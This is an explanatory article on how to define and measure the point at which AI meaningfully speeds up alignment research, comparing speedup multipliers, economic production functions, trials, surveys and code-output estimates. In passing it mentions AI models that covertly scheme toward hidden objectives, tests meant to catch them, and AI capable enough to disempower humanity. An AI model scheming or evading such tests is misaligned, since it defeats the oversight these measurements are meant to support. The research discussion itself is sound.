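# When AI Becomes Useful Enough to Speed Up Alignment Research: Definitions and Measurements

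## What the threshold is meant to mark

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, even when those systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. Under several plans for building advanced AI safely, AI would do a large share of this work. These plans depend on AI reaching a usefulness threshold, the point at which it speeds up alignment research enough to matter for the plan. A developer that misjudges whether AI has reached this threshold may slow down at the wrong time or rely on research help that AI can't yet provide.

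### Empirical, conceptual and formal work

Researchers check different kinds of alignment work in different ways, and this affects how much of it AI can take over. Empirical alignment research tests ideas by running experiments on models. A typical problem is sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to go along with a user's mistaken belief. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied attempts to reduce sycophancy and nine other failures. Each round consists of proposing a training method, training a small model with it, scoring the model on several tests for the failure, and then running a further test that was not used to develop the method. The model also has to keep its general abilities, since a crude fix could make it worse at mathematics or at following instructions. AI agents proposed the methods in this study. A human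 researcher would follow much the same steps and would also get a score at the end.

Conceptual alignment research is work that people judge mainly by argument, because neither an experiment nor a formal proof settles it. One example is how to combine several pieces of safety evidence into one verdict, which *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses at length. Suppose a developer has three tests for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden objective, and each test would miss a scheming model one time in ten. If the tests fail independently, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If all three rest on the same mistaken assumption, they miss it together, one time in ten. The developer has to judge which figure is closer to the truth, and cannot find out by releasing a possibly dangerous system.

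Formal work proves theorems about idealised versions of a problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) studies AI debate, a method in which one AI defends a claim, another attacks it, and a human judges only a small piece of the dispute. In one example, an AI named Alice defends a claim that is true if most published papers in a field support it, and she lists two-thirds of the papers as supporting it. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so at least one-sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those on her list, are listed wrongly. Her opponent, Bob, therefore has at least a one in four chance of finding a false entry by checking a listed paper at random, and ten independent picks would all miss at most about 6% of the time. Random checking fails if Alice lists 50 papers out of 99, because a single false entry would overturn the majority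 and Bob would have to check every one. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Alice loses if Bob can show that her case is that fragile, and they prove that honesty is then the best strategy for both sides.

The boundaries between these kinds of work are loose. The proof about debate treats human judgement as a source of answers that the debaters can consult, but it cannot establish whether real judges behave enough like that. Some questions also become testable over time. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of deceptive models, once a matter for theory and now a subject of experiments. He classifies research by how people can evaluate it, so Einstein's relativity is not conceptual in his sense, because physicists could check it by mathematics and prediction. On this basis, he is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment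 research, which resembles ordinary science, and more worried about conceptual work, where human experts have a poor record of reaching agreement.

### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith argues for using AI in alignment research because safely building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could take a huge amount of difficult work in very little time, and human researchers are slow and scarce. In an earlier essay in the same series, he describes the time pressure as a contest between two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, more capable AI helps developers build still more capable AI. In the safety loop, people safely use AI to get better at making new systems safe, estimating how risky those systems are, and holding development back when necessary. These improvements let them safely use the next, more capable AI, which can help them improve further. If alignment research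 keeps depending on human labour while capabilities research does not, he expects developers to quickly end up with systems they cannot control, unless they show a great deal of restraint.

Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace the capabilities loop or else to restrain it. This requires AI that is capable enough to improve safety "radically" but, given the precautions in place, has no way to disempower humanity. He calls the range of capability that meets both conditions a sweet spot. It matters mostly for timing. If developers can slow down for only a limited period, doing so inside the sweet spot lets them use that time for AI-driven safety work, while an earlier pause allows less of it. He concedes that practising restraint early might make later restraint easier. A developer following this advice has to recognise when AI reaches the lower edge of the range, which is a usefulness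 threshold.

The sweet spot may not exist. Carlsmith allows that AI good enough to help could already be dangerous, or that developers could pass through the range too fast to use it. The abilities that safety work needs might also arrive well after those that automate capabilities research. Some critics reject the approach altogether because they think AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe until humans have made radical progress on alignment themselves. Carlsmith attributes a version of this view to the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation, who thought as of early 2024 that people should enhance human cognition first.

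### From the 2022 proposal to the 2026 target

In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed aiming for a "minimum viable product" for alignment. In business, the term means the simplest version of a product that does its job. Here it meant an AI system aligned and capable enough to help align its successors. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, made this goal part of the company's plan, which included building a system able to "make faster and better alignment research progress than humans can". The three expected that such a system would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, and that people would find it much easier to evaluate research than to produce it. They also acknowledged that the plan might fail because the least capable models that could help might already be too dangerous to use without proper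 alignment.

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then run this system on vast amounts of computing power. It hoped to solve the core technical problems within four years and pledged a fifth of the computing power it had already secured.

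OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. One source added that the team had never learned how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the final year.

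OpenAI kept a version of this goal after the team ended. In September 2026, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern" and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It added that such a system can also be an automated alignment researcher. The target has therefore broadened from a system for alignment research in 2023 to one for AI research in general, which OpenAI could use on alignment. In *An Alien Mind*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes using such a system on the alignment problem as part of OpenAI's most urgent priority, and warns that alignment may still not progress fast enough relative to the models' general intelligence.

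### Three senses of "useful"

People who disagree about whether AI has passed the threshold often have different thresholds in mind. In the weakest sense, AI is useful if it gives researchers some help. AI plainly met this standard by January 2026 at Anthropic, the Claude developer that Leike had joined. His essay *Alignment is not solved* reports that Claude was writing almost all of the research code there and doing most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll from around November 2025, which recorded managers' opinions rather than their teams' output, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

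AI can also be useful in the sense that it helps enough to change a plan, and how much help that takes depends on the plan. Bowkis and colleagues describe, and later criticise, a typical one. In this plan, developers build agents that can do empirical alignment work, confirm that the agents are not scheming, and automate more of the research with each generation. They hand over the main responsibility once agents outperform humans at all relevant alignment tasks. The early stages need agents that can write code and run experiments while humans still choose the research directions and weigh the evidence. Carlsmith's requirement of "radical" improvement is similar, though he gives no figure for it.

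In the most demanding sense, the threshold marks the point at which AI could replace researchers. Carlsmith understands the minimum viable product this way, as AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Humans might still supervise the work of such AI. He reserves the term "hand-off" for when they no longer play any meaningful part in ensuring its quality or safety.

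Two people can agree that Claude writes a team's code and that humans still decide what the team should study, yet disagree about whether AI is useful for alignment research.

### Six parts of a testable definition

More concrete wording can still leave the threshold unclear. OpenAI defines its research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is clearly more precise than "useful", but it leaves much unclear, including how much people may intervene. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention, and those successes wouldn't count if the intern had to work alone. OpenAI also reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures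 work handed to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

A definition that people can test has to name six things.

| Part | What it has to state | What OpenAI's intern definition supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Which kinds of alignment research, and which tasks within them | "Well-defined research tasks", with no separate standard for alignment |
| Baseline | Who would do the work without AI, and with what tools | A skilled researcher, as a gauge of task length only |
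| Unit | What to count, such as time, finished tasks or researchers replaced | Length of task |
| Threshold value | The figure that counts as passing | "A few days", with no success rate |
| Budget | Limits on spending for AI, experiments and human supervision | None |
| Evidence | The observation that would settle the question | OpenAI's own measurements, with no decisive one named |

The kind of work a definition covers matters because success in one area may not carry over to another. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the full paper on the sycophancy experiments, limits its findings to problems that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and says they may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The experiments could count as evidence that AI has met a threshold defined only by measurable failures,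 but they would be weak evidence if the definition also included judging how far several safety tests share the same flaw.

The measured gain from the same AI can vary with the baseline. If this year's tools triple a team's output compared with using no AI, but last year's tools had already doubled it, the gain over last year is only 1.5 times.

The Superalignment pledge did not fix a budget, so it could be read as promising either 20% a year for four years or 5% a year, a fourfold difference in computing power. Carlsmith's sweet spot has no fixed budget either, because he assumes that developers will devote large amounts of computing power to safety work but declines to say how much.

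In 2023, OpenAI set a standard of evidence for solving the whole problem, which was that it would have to convince the machine learning and safety community that it had succeeded. It offered no matching test for having built the automated researcher. Persuading experts may also be a poor test when AI has done the research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

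With all six parts filled in, a definition might read as follows (the figures are invented). A team of twenty working on experiments to reduce sycophancy completes as many independently replicated results in one month with AI as it would in three months without it. The cost is at most $1,000 per researcher per day, and the team has the same computing power for experiments with or without AI. The comparison comes from a trial that randomly assigns projects to the two conditions. A definition this specific would make clear what people disagree about, such as whether a threefold speedup is too low or sycophancy is too easy a problem.

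Four proposed definitions recur in discussions of the threshold, and each uses a different unit. A speedup multiplier is the factor by which AI raises the pace of researchers' work or of research progress as a whole. A task-share definition sets the proportion of alignment research tasks that AI must be able to do. A human-researcher equivalent is the amount of AI labour that would replace one researcher of a stated skill, so a developer can express its AI workforce as a number of people. Expert parity means that AI performs a stated kind of research as well as the best human researchers do.

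## Defining a research speedup

A company's report that AI makes its researchers four times more productive can mean very different amounts of help. Anthropic reported a 4x gain in April 2026, in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Mythos Preview. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt criticizes Anthropic for not making clear what the figure meant. On one straightforward reading, a true 4x gain would have cut his median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder from four years to about 1.3 years. His best guess for the actual gain, on the same reading, was about 1.55x.

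### What "4x more productive" can mean

The reading that alarmed Greenblatt is serial labour acceleration, the factor by which all staff would have to work faster, without AI, to be as productive as they are with it. He defines it as the X at which a company would be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up and have its employees do everything X times faster, including meetings and thinking, without burning out. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a 10x gain of this kind to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside.

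Parallel labour acceleration measures the same help as the factor by which the staff would have to grow, without AI, to match their present productivity with it, assuming the new people have similar skills and know the company equally well. Ten times as many people would get much less done than the same people working ten times faster, because some steps have to happen in order. In Epoch AI's example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test one round of improvements before the next. The parallel figure for a given amount of AI help should therefore be higher than the serial figure. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched a 10x serial gain by hiring any number of people.

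Acceleration of current work is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This is probably the easiest figure to estimate, because people can look back at a finished task and imagine doing it without AI. However, it takes the week's tasks as given, and people may have chosen some of them only because AI was available.

Value uplift avoids that problem. It is the factor by which AI raises the value of a person's output, rather than the speed at which they finish tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers about both. One of its value questions was how many months people would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. These are the serial and parallel questions applied to one person.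 The median value answers were between 1.4x and 2x, while the median speed answer was 3x.

### One researcher's week

AI can speed up one part of research much more than the whole. In a hypothetical example, an alignment researcher without AI spends 20 hours a week writing code for experiments and 20 hours on everything else, such as choosing the experiments and interpreting the results. If AI makes her coding four times faster and doesn't change the rest, she could finish the same work in 25 hours instead of 40, a speedup of 1.6x.

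However, she still spends 20 hours on each kind of work, so she now produces four times as much code. Without AI, this week's work would have taken 80 hours of coding and 20 hours of other work. That is 100 hours instead of 40, so AI has accelerated her current work by 2.5x. The value of the week depends on how useful the extra code is without extra thought about what to test. Suppose the value is the square root of the product of the amount of code and the amount of other work. Four times the code then doubles the week's value. She could reach the same value without AI by working twice as fast at everything, so her serial labour acceleration is also 2x. If it would take three people like her to match that value without AI, because they need time to coordinate, her parallel labour acceleration is 3x.

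Now suppose she spends four of her coding hours building an interactive dashboard for her data, which would have taken 120 hours by hand and which she would never have attempted without AI. Her 40-hour week now includes work that would have taken 204 hours by hand. If the dashboard is worth about as much to the project as the code she gave up for it, the value of her week has not changed.

| Measure | Comparison | Gain |
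|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old week's tasks | 40 hours by hand, 25 with AI | 1.6x |
| Value uplift, and serial labour acceleration | Worth of the week with and without AI | 2x |
| Acceleration of current work, no dashboard | 100 hours by hand, 40 with AI | 2.5x |
| Acceleration of current work, with dashboard | 204 hours by hand, 40 with AI | 5.1x |
| Speed on AI-assisted tasks only, with dashboard | 184 hours by hand, 20 with AI | 9.2x |

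METR (2026), in a note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks, argues that value uplift should lie between the speed gain on old tasks and the speed gain on new ones, as it does here. The researcher could have used AI to do 1.6 times as much of everything in her old week. She chose a different mix, so presumably that mix is worth at least as much. If she worked 2.5 times faster without AI, she could reproduce her new week exactly, and she might find a better use for the speed. She therefore needs a speedup of at most 2.5x to match the new week's value.

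Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove the result for people who allocate their time optimally, provided that doubling every task doubles the total value. The gap between the two bounds grows as AI's effect becomes more uneven across tasks. In METR's example of an engineer who divides the day between documents and code changes, the value gain is between 33% and 50% if coding becomes twice as fast, and between 67% and 200% if it becomes five times as fast.

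METR's researchers call work like the dashboard a "Cadillac task", one that people take on only because AI has reduced the time it takes. Cunningham and Whitfill show that, with such tasks, the speed gain on new work can overstate the gain in value by any factor. Before AI, the researcher judged that a dashboard was not worth 120 hours, and being able to build it in four does not make it more valuable. METR (2026), a study of coding sessions, reports that Anthropic's staff said 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have been done. The study treats the time saved on AI-assisted tasks as a soft upper limit on the overall gain, partly because some of those tasks would not otherwise have been done and partly because people also do work without AI.

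The ordering can fail if people choose their tasks badly, for instance because they enjoy building things with AI. In the comments at Redwood Research, a reader of Greenblatt's essay raised a separate problem with serial labour acceleration. Faster humans would still write less code than humans with AI, because coding by hand would remain slow compared with their other work. In the example, the researcher working at double speed produces code that would have taken her 40 hours before and other work that would have taken another 40, whereas with AI the figures are 80 and 20. Someone has to judge that these two weeks are equally valuable, which time sheets can't show.

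### From labour to research progress

An agreed figure for labour is not enough to determine how much faster research advances, because research also depends on computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need computing power to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there is nothing worth running. The research progress multiplier, which is the rate of progress with AI divided by the rate without it, therefore has to account for both labour and computing power.

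Economists describe such combinations with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. The most common is the Cobb-Douglas function, which for research can take this form:

research progress = labour^a × compute^(1 − a)

Here "compute" means experiment compute, the computing power that researchers use to train and test models. The exponent *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much progress depends on labour. If labour quadruples and compute stays the same, progress rises by a factor of 4^a, so it doubles when *a* is 0.5. If labour and compute both quadruple, so does progress. The value of the researcher's week followed the same formula, with code and other work as the inputs.

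Under Cobb-Douglas, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute, though at a worsening rate. This may be too generous. A CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") lets the modeller choose how easily one input replaces the other:

research progress = [a × labour^ρ + (1 − a) × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is high when the inputs are substitutes, which Kwa (2026) compares to butter and margarine. It is near zero when they are complements, like left and right shoes, so the scarcer input limits progress. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. The choice of σ matters most for large gains. If *a* and σ are both 0.5, quadrupling labour multiplies progress by 1.6, compared with 2 under Cobb-Douglas, and no amount of labour can bring the multiplier above 2 unless compute grows too.

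### Greenblatt's estimate for AI research

Greenblatt assumes that if staff worked X times faster and also had X times the experiment compute, AI research would go X times faster. He thinks a Cobb-Douglas function describes the trade-off between labour and compute better than a strongly complementary one, at least for increases of less than about 30x. He sets the exponents at 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute.

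A serial labour acceleration of 4x with unchanged compute then speeds up AI research by 4^0.55, or about 2.15x. Overall AI progress speeds up by less, because some of it comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not directly change. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. The overall speedup is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75x. Doubling the rate of overall progress would require a 2.5x research speedup, and so a serial labour acceleration of about 5.3x.

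Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The same calculation gives very different answers for these two values.

| Labour exponent | AI research progress from 4x labour | Overall AI progress from 4x labour | Labour needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.3x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 2.15x | 1.75x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.6x | 2.1x | 3.7x |

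Greenblatt says the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies that doubling overall progress takes about 8x labour. Anthropic wrote that doubling progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the 4x it observed, which would be about 40x if the 4x referred to serial labour. Greenblatt rejects the 40x figure, and even with his lowest exponent, 40x labour would more than double the pace of progress. He says Anthropic may have meant only that its survey answers would reach 40x by the time progress had actually doubled.

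AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes two earlier models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE, which divide research into many tasks and combine the percentage of tasks automated with the available computing power, rather than starting from a labour multiplier.

Cotra gives labour and compute equal weight, so the labour gain has to be the square of the research gain. She estimates that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times faster, which initially takes a 4–9x gain in labour. Faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so the labour gain has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She thinks the required gain may be about 10x after several months. Greenblatt leaves this effect out because he estimates the speed of research at a single moment.

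The same uncertainty affects the reverse conversion, from observed progress to labour. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's estimates for Anthropic that AI is speeding up progress there by a factor of about 1.7. With Greenblatt's central exponents and fixed compute, this implies a labour gain of about 3.7x. His alternative exponents imply gains from 2.8x to 11x.

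Compute has probably not stayed fixed either. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power, and that counting this increase lowers AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's estimate of 80% to below half. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether to credit the result to AI or to extra chips that Anthropic may have bought because AI had made its researchers more productive.

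### Does alignment research depend more on labour?

Greenblatt chose his exponents for AI research in general. Labour arguably counts for more in alignment research, at least in its conceptual and formal parts. A researcher deciding whether three tests for scheming rest on the same mistaken assumption mostly needs time to think and good critics, and a larger cluster of chips would help only a little. The same is true of proving a theorem about debate. Running an AI assistant for this work also takes computing power, but that is inference, which counts here as part of the cost of labour.

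Suppose, purely for illustration, that alignment research had a labour exponent of 0.8. A serial labour acceleration of 4x would then speed up alignment progress by about 3x (4^0.8), compared with 2.15x for AI research in general and 1.75x for overall AI progress. The same gain in labour would advance a developer's safety work considerably faster than its capabilities, which is the outcome required in Carlsmith's account of two feedback loops.

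Empirical alignment research fits this argument less well. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, each proposed method needed its own training run. Agents that propose ten times as many methods need about ten times as many training runs, unless they also get better at discarding bad ideas before training. Results from small models may not carry over to the most capable models, which cost the most to experiment on. OpenAI's Superalignment team repeatedly requested chips, so it evidently thought it needed them as well as people.

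A developer might estimate the labour exponent from spending. If a team divides its budget freely and optimally, a Cobb-Douglas function implies that labour's share of the budget equals the labour exponent. A team that spends 80% of its money on people and AI assistants, and 20% on experiments, would have an exponent of 0.8. But AI companies usually allocate computing power to their alignment teams. A team may spend little on experiments because the company has given the chips to others, and its spending would then make its work look less dependent on compute than it is. Such a team might benefit more from extra compute than from extra labour.

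The argument also assumes that AI speeds up alignment researchers as much as their colleagues. If AI is better at writing code than at weighing arguments, it will help least in the conceptual work where labour matters most. Kwa's analysis of coding gains suggests that this limit could be severe. If a researcher spends half her time on work that AI cannot speed up, and that work is a strict complement to the code, better coding can at most double her output. At an exponent of 0.8, a 2x labour gain speeds up alignment progress by about 1.75x, which is the speedup in overall AI progress that Greenblatt expects from a 4x labour gain. Alignment research would therefore lose the whole advantage of being less dependent on compute if AI helped its researchers half as much as their colleagues.

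The case for a high labour exponent therefore seems sound for conceptual work but weak for large experiments, and a single figure for the whole field would hide this difference. The more alignment research depends on labour, the more it also depends on the quality of AI help. At an exponent of 0.8, an AI that adds little to labour would speed up progress very little, even if the team had plenty of chips.

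### Writing the multiplier into a threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold of this kind for AI research. As Cotra summarises it, the company must observe or expect capabilities advancing at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI's contribution rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power. This wording specifies the quantity and the baseline and rules out some other explanations, but it leaves room for dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

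A pilot survey of forecasters shows how much detail a multiplier needs. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, "3x" means that some two-year period before 2029 brings as large a relative increase in effective compute as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The increase in effective compute between two models is the factor by which developers would have had to scale up the earlier model's training compute, using the algorithms of its time, to match the later model. A model trained with twice the computing power, and with algorithms that need half as much for the same result, represents a 4x increase. Even with this definition, some participants seem to have understood the question differently.

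Alignment research has no obvious counterpart to effective compute. For sycophancy, a developer could compare how long a team takes to reduce it by a given amount with and without AI. For conceptual work, the developer would have to rely on experts to judge how much the team had achieved, and the experts might disagree.

A speedup multiplier for alignment research also needs a baseline that matches the plan. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using a newer model took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using an older model reached in eight, a 1.8x speedup. This figure doesn't directly measure the speedup over working without AI.

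The quantity being multiplied can matter even more. "AI must make alignment research three times faster" might refer to the pace of current tasks, and a few dashboards could meet that threshold. If it refers to serial labour, it requires a 3x labour gain by definition. If it refers to alignment progress with fixed experiment compute, it requires a labour gain of about 4x at an exponent of 0.8 and more than 7x at Greenblatt's 0.55. A developer that defines the threshold in terms of progress should therefore state the exponent it assumes and how much experiment compute the team will have. It should also state how long the gain must last, since a team that triples its pace for a month by clearing a backlog of easy experiments may not be able to sustain it.

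## Measuring a research speedup

The same team cannot do the same month's work twice, once with AI and once without, so researchers estimate the speedup indirectly, from randomised trials, staff surveys, the amount of code a company produces, or the pace at which its models improve. Nearly all published estimates concern software development or AI research in general, so researchers need to adapt each method somewhat to use it for alignment research.

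### Randomised trials

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 open-source developers. It randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for and compared how long the tasks took. Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

Random assignment matters because people who are free to choose will use AI on the tasks that suit it, and some of those tasks would have gone quickly anyway. With enough tasks, random assignment evens out such differences. The study had only sixteen developers, though, and they used models from the period of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Kwa, who works at METR, also attributes part of the result to inexperience with AI. The slowdown is now almost no evidence about current tools. But the gap between the speedup developers believed they got and the measured result, about 40 percentage points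 on average, is still one of the better reasons to distrust people's estimates of their own speedup.

METR followed this with a trial covering late 2025. According to Kwa, AI was by then helping developers so much that their reluctance to work without it prevented METR from measuring the gain in a randomised trial. If the people or tasks that benefit most drop out, the trial will understate the gain. METR also expects such trials to become more expensive, because doing a task without AI, as the control group must, takes more and more effort compared with doing it with AI.

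The choice of tasks also makes a measured speedup hard to convert into a gain in value. Developers who know they may have to do a task without AI will probably not propose the 120-hour dashboard, but they may propose something more ambitious than they would have attempted before AI existed. METR thinks the tasks in both its trials fell somewhere between the old mix of work and the new one. If so, the trials measured neither the speedup on the old mix nor the speedup on the new one.

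Alignment researchers would probably also resist working without AI. A company could instead randomly assign each project to use either its newest model or one from a year earlier, much as METR compared two models on a fixed research task. Each team might try to reduce a different failure, such as sycophancy, with the same amount of compute for experiments. Assessors who did not know which model a team had used would then score the result on tests that the team had not seen. The company would still need another estimate to compare the newest model with working without AI.

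Timing is less useful for conceptual work, because researchers can finish quickly by writing a bad argument. The organisers could instead write safety arguments containing deliberate errors, such as treating two tests for scheming as independent when they share an assumption, and count how many errors researchers find in a day with each model. This task would have right answers, but it would only cover kinds of error the organisers had already thought of, which are arguably less important than the ones nobody has thought of.

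### Surveys of staff

Surveys are much cheaper, and a company can run one without taking away anyone's tools. The 349 people in METR's survey of February to April 2026 included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. Respondents reported median gains of 1.4x to 2x in value and 3x in speed. They also estimated how the gain in value changed over time, with a median of 1.3x for March 2025 (in retrospect), 2x for March 2026, and a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027.

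The survey answers are not very consistent. A person who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that a month without AI is worth about half as much as a month with it. METR designed two questions whose answers should match in this way, and found a meaningful gap between them. METR also expected people to say they would need more copies of themselves than months of their own time, but the answers did not clearly show this. Respondents may not have distinguished serial from parallel gains.

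Selection bias could also have raised the figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the 2025 trial and had corrected for it. It also examined seven people who reported gains of 10x or more on at least two value questions. It could see the resulting work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

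Anthropic's 4x figure came from a Slack poll of 130 people. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about how long their present tasks would have taken by hand. That measures the acceleration of current work, which can be inflated by a few dashboards that would have been slow to build by hand. If Anthropic's staff overstate their gains in the same proportion as METR's respondents, their 4x corresponds to a value uplift of roughly 1.9x to 2.7x. This correction is rough because the two groups do different work and answered different questions.

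Anthropic's earlier surveys, on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, were even weaker, with fewer than 20 respondents each. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, which relied on one of these surveys, and criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, which matters in a sample that small. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but it did so because of other evidence.

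By October 2026 the self-reported figure had tripled. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff, voting with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra observes that this lines up surprisingly well with her own estimate of about 10x. The agreement may be luck, because her estimate is very uncertain, METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people voting by emoji can usually see how their colleagues have voted.

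The nearest equivalent for alignment is Leike's informal poll of November 2025, in which Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep AI. If that was the most they would give up, 75 to 90 people with AI were worth 100 without it, a parallel labour acceleration of about 1.1x to 1.3x. Staff reported 4x the following March. Better models may explain some of the difference, and managers may have been reluctant to lose people. AI may also have helped alignment teams less than others, or managers may be more sceptical of AI's benefits than the people using the tools.

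METR recommends surveying managers or productivity researchers because they are closer to being experts on what AI spending achieves. A survey of alignment staff could put METR's value questions to team managers and ask for separate answers about experiments and conceptual work. METR also suggests giving respondents some chance of losing AI access for a month, so that their answers about what they would pay to keep it have real consequences. A company that did this on its alignment teams could compare the teams' output without AI to their managers' predictions.

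### Inferring the gain from code

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. This doesn't mean that research increased by the same factor, and Kwa tries to estimate how large a research gain it implies. He defines this gain in the same way as serial labour acceleration, and gives the conclusion as his own opinion, not METR's.

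He starts by assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI does not speed up anything else they do. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, the gain is the increase in code (8x) raised to the power of coding's share of time (0.5), which is about 2.8x.

This calculation treats code and other work as moderately good substitutes, which may be wrong. Kwa therefore repeats it using a CES function with different values of σ, the elasticity of substitution. If the two kinds of work are complements, faster coding leads researchers to spend more of their time on everything else, so total code can rise eightfold only if AI has made coding extremely fast. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more of their time coding, so a smaller gain in code per hour produces the same rise.

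| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time on coding, with AI | Serial labour acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The final column barely changes, partly because the observed increase in code output happens to be close to a factor of e² (about 7.4), where the result is least sensitive to σ. Kwa also argues that σ cannot be very low, since Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time coding.

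So far the model treats all code alike, but AI probably speeds up work on low-stakes code more than work on code where a mistake would be serious. When Kwa accounts for this, the gain falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x, and his central estimate is about 2.5x.

The calculation assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without access to AI, and they added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa takes 1.83 from this range, a figure he calls sketchy, and finds that the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4x and the researcher's gain to about 2x. He doubts that wordiness distorts the count by much more than that. Code per contributor had already reached 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was writing most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times, so the later growth can't come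 from replacing human code with wordier AI code.

Low-value code may be the bigger worry. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to draw diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. The model partly accounts for such code, because extra code adds less and less value when other work does not keep pace, but it does not account for people writing code because they enjoy it.

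One colleague, Nate Rush, finds a 2x gain plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing closer to 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's basic formula then gives a gain of about 1.6x, almost exactly Greenblatt's guess for Mythos. Rush is also more concerned about who is counted, since Anthropic includes anyone who has written code there in the past twelve months. A commenter on Kwa's essay with experience in product development says that faster coding lets a team test more ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

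Kwa's 2.8x could also be too low. If AI makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times faster, the estimate rises to 3.2x. The most important number may be the share for coding, which he held fixed at 50%, based on what people he asked thought reasonable. The formula gives 1.9x at 30% and 4.3x at 70%, a much wider range than anything in the table.

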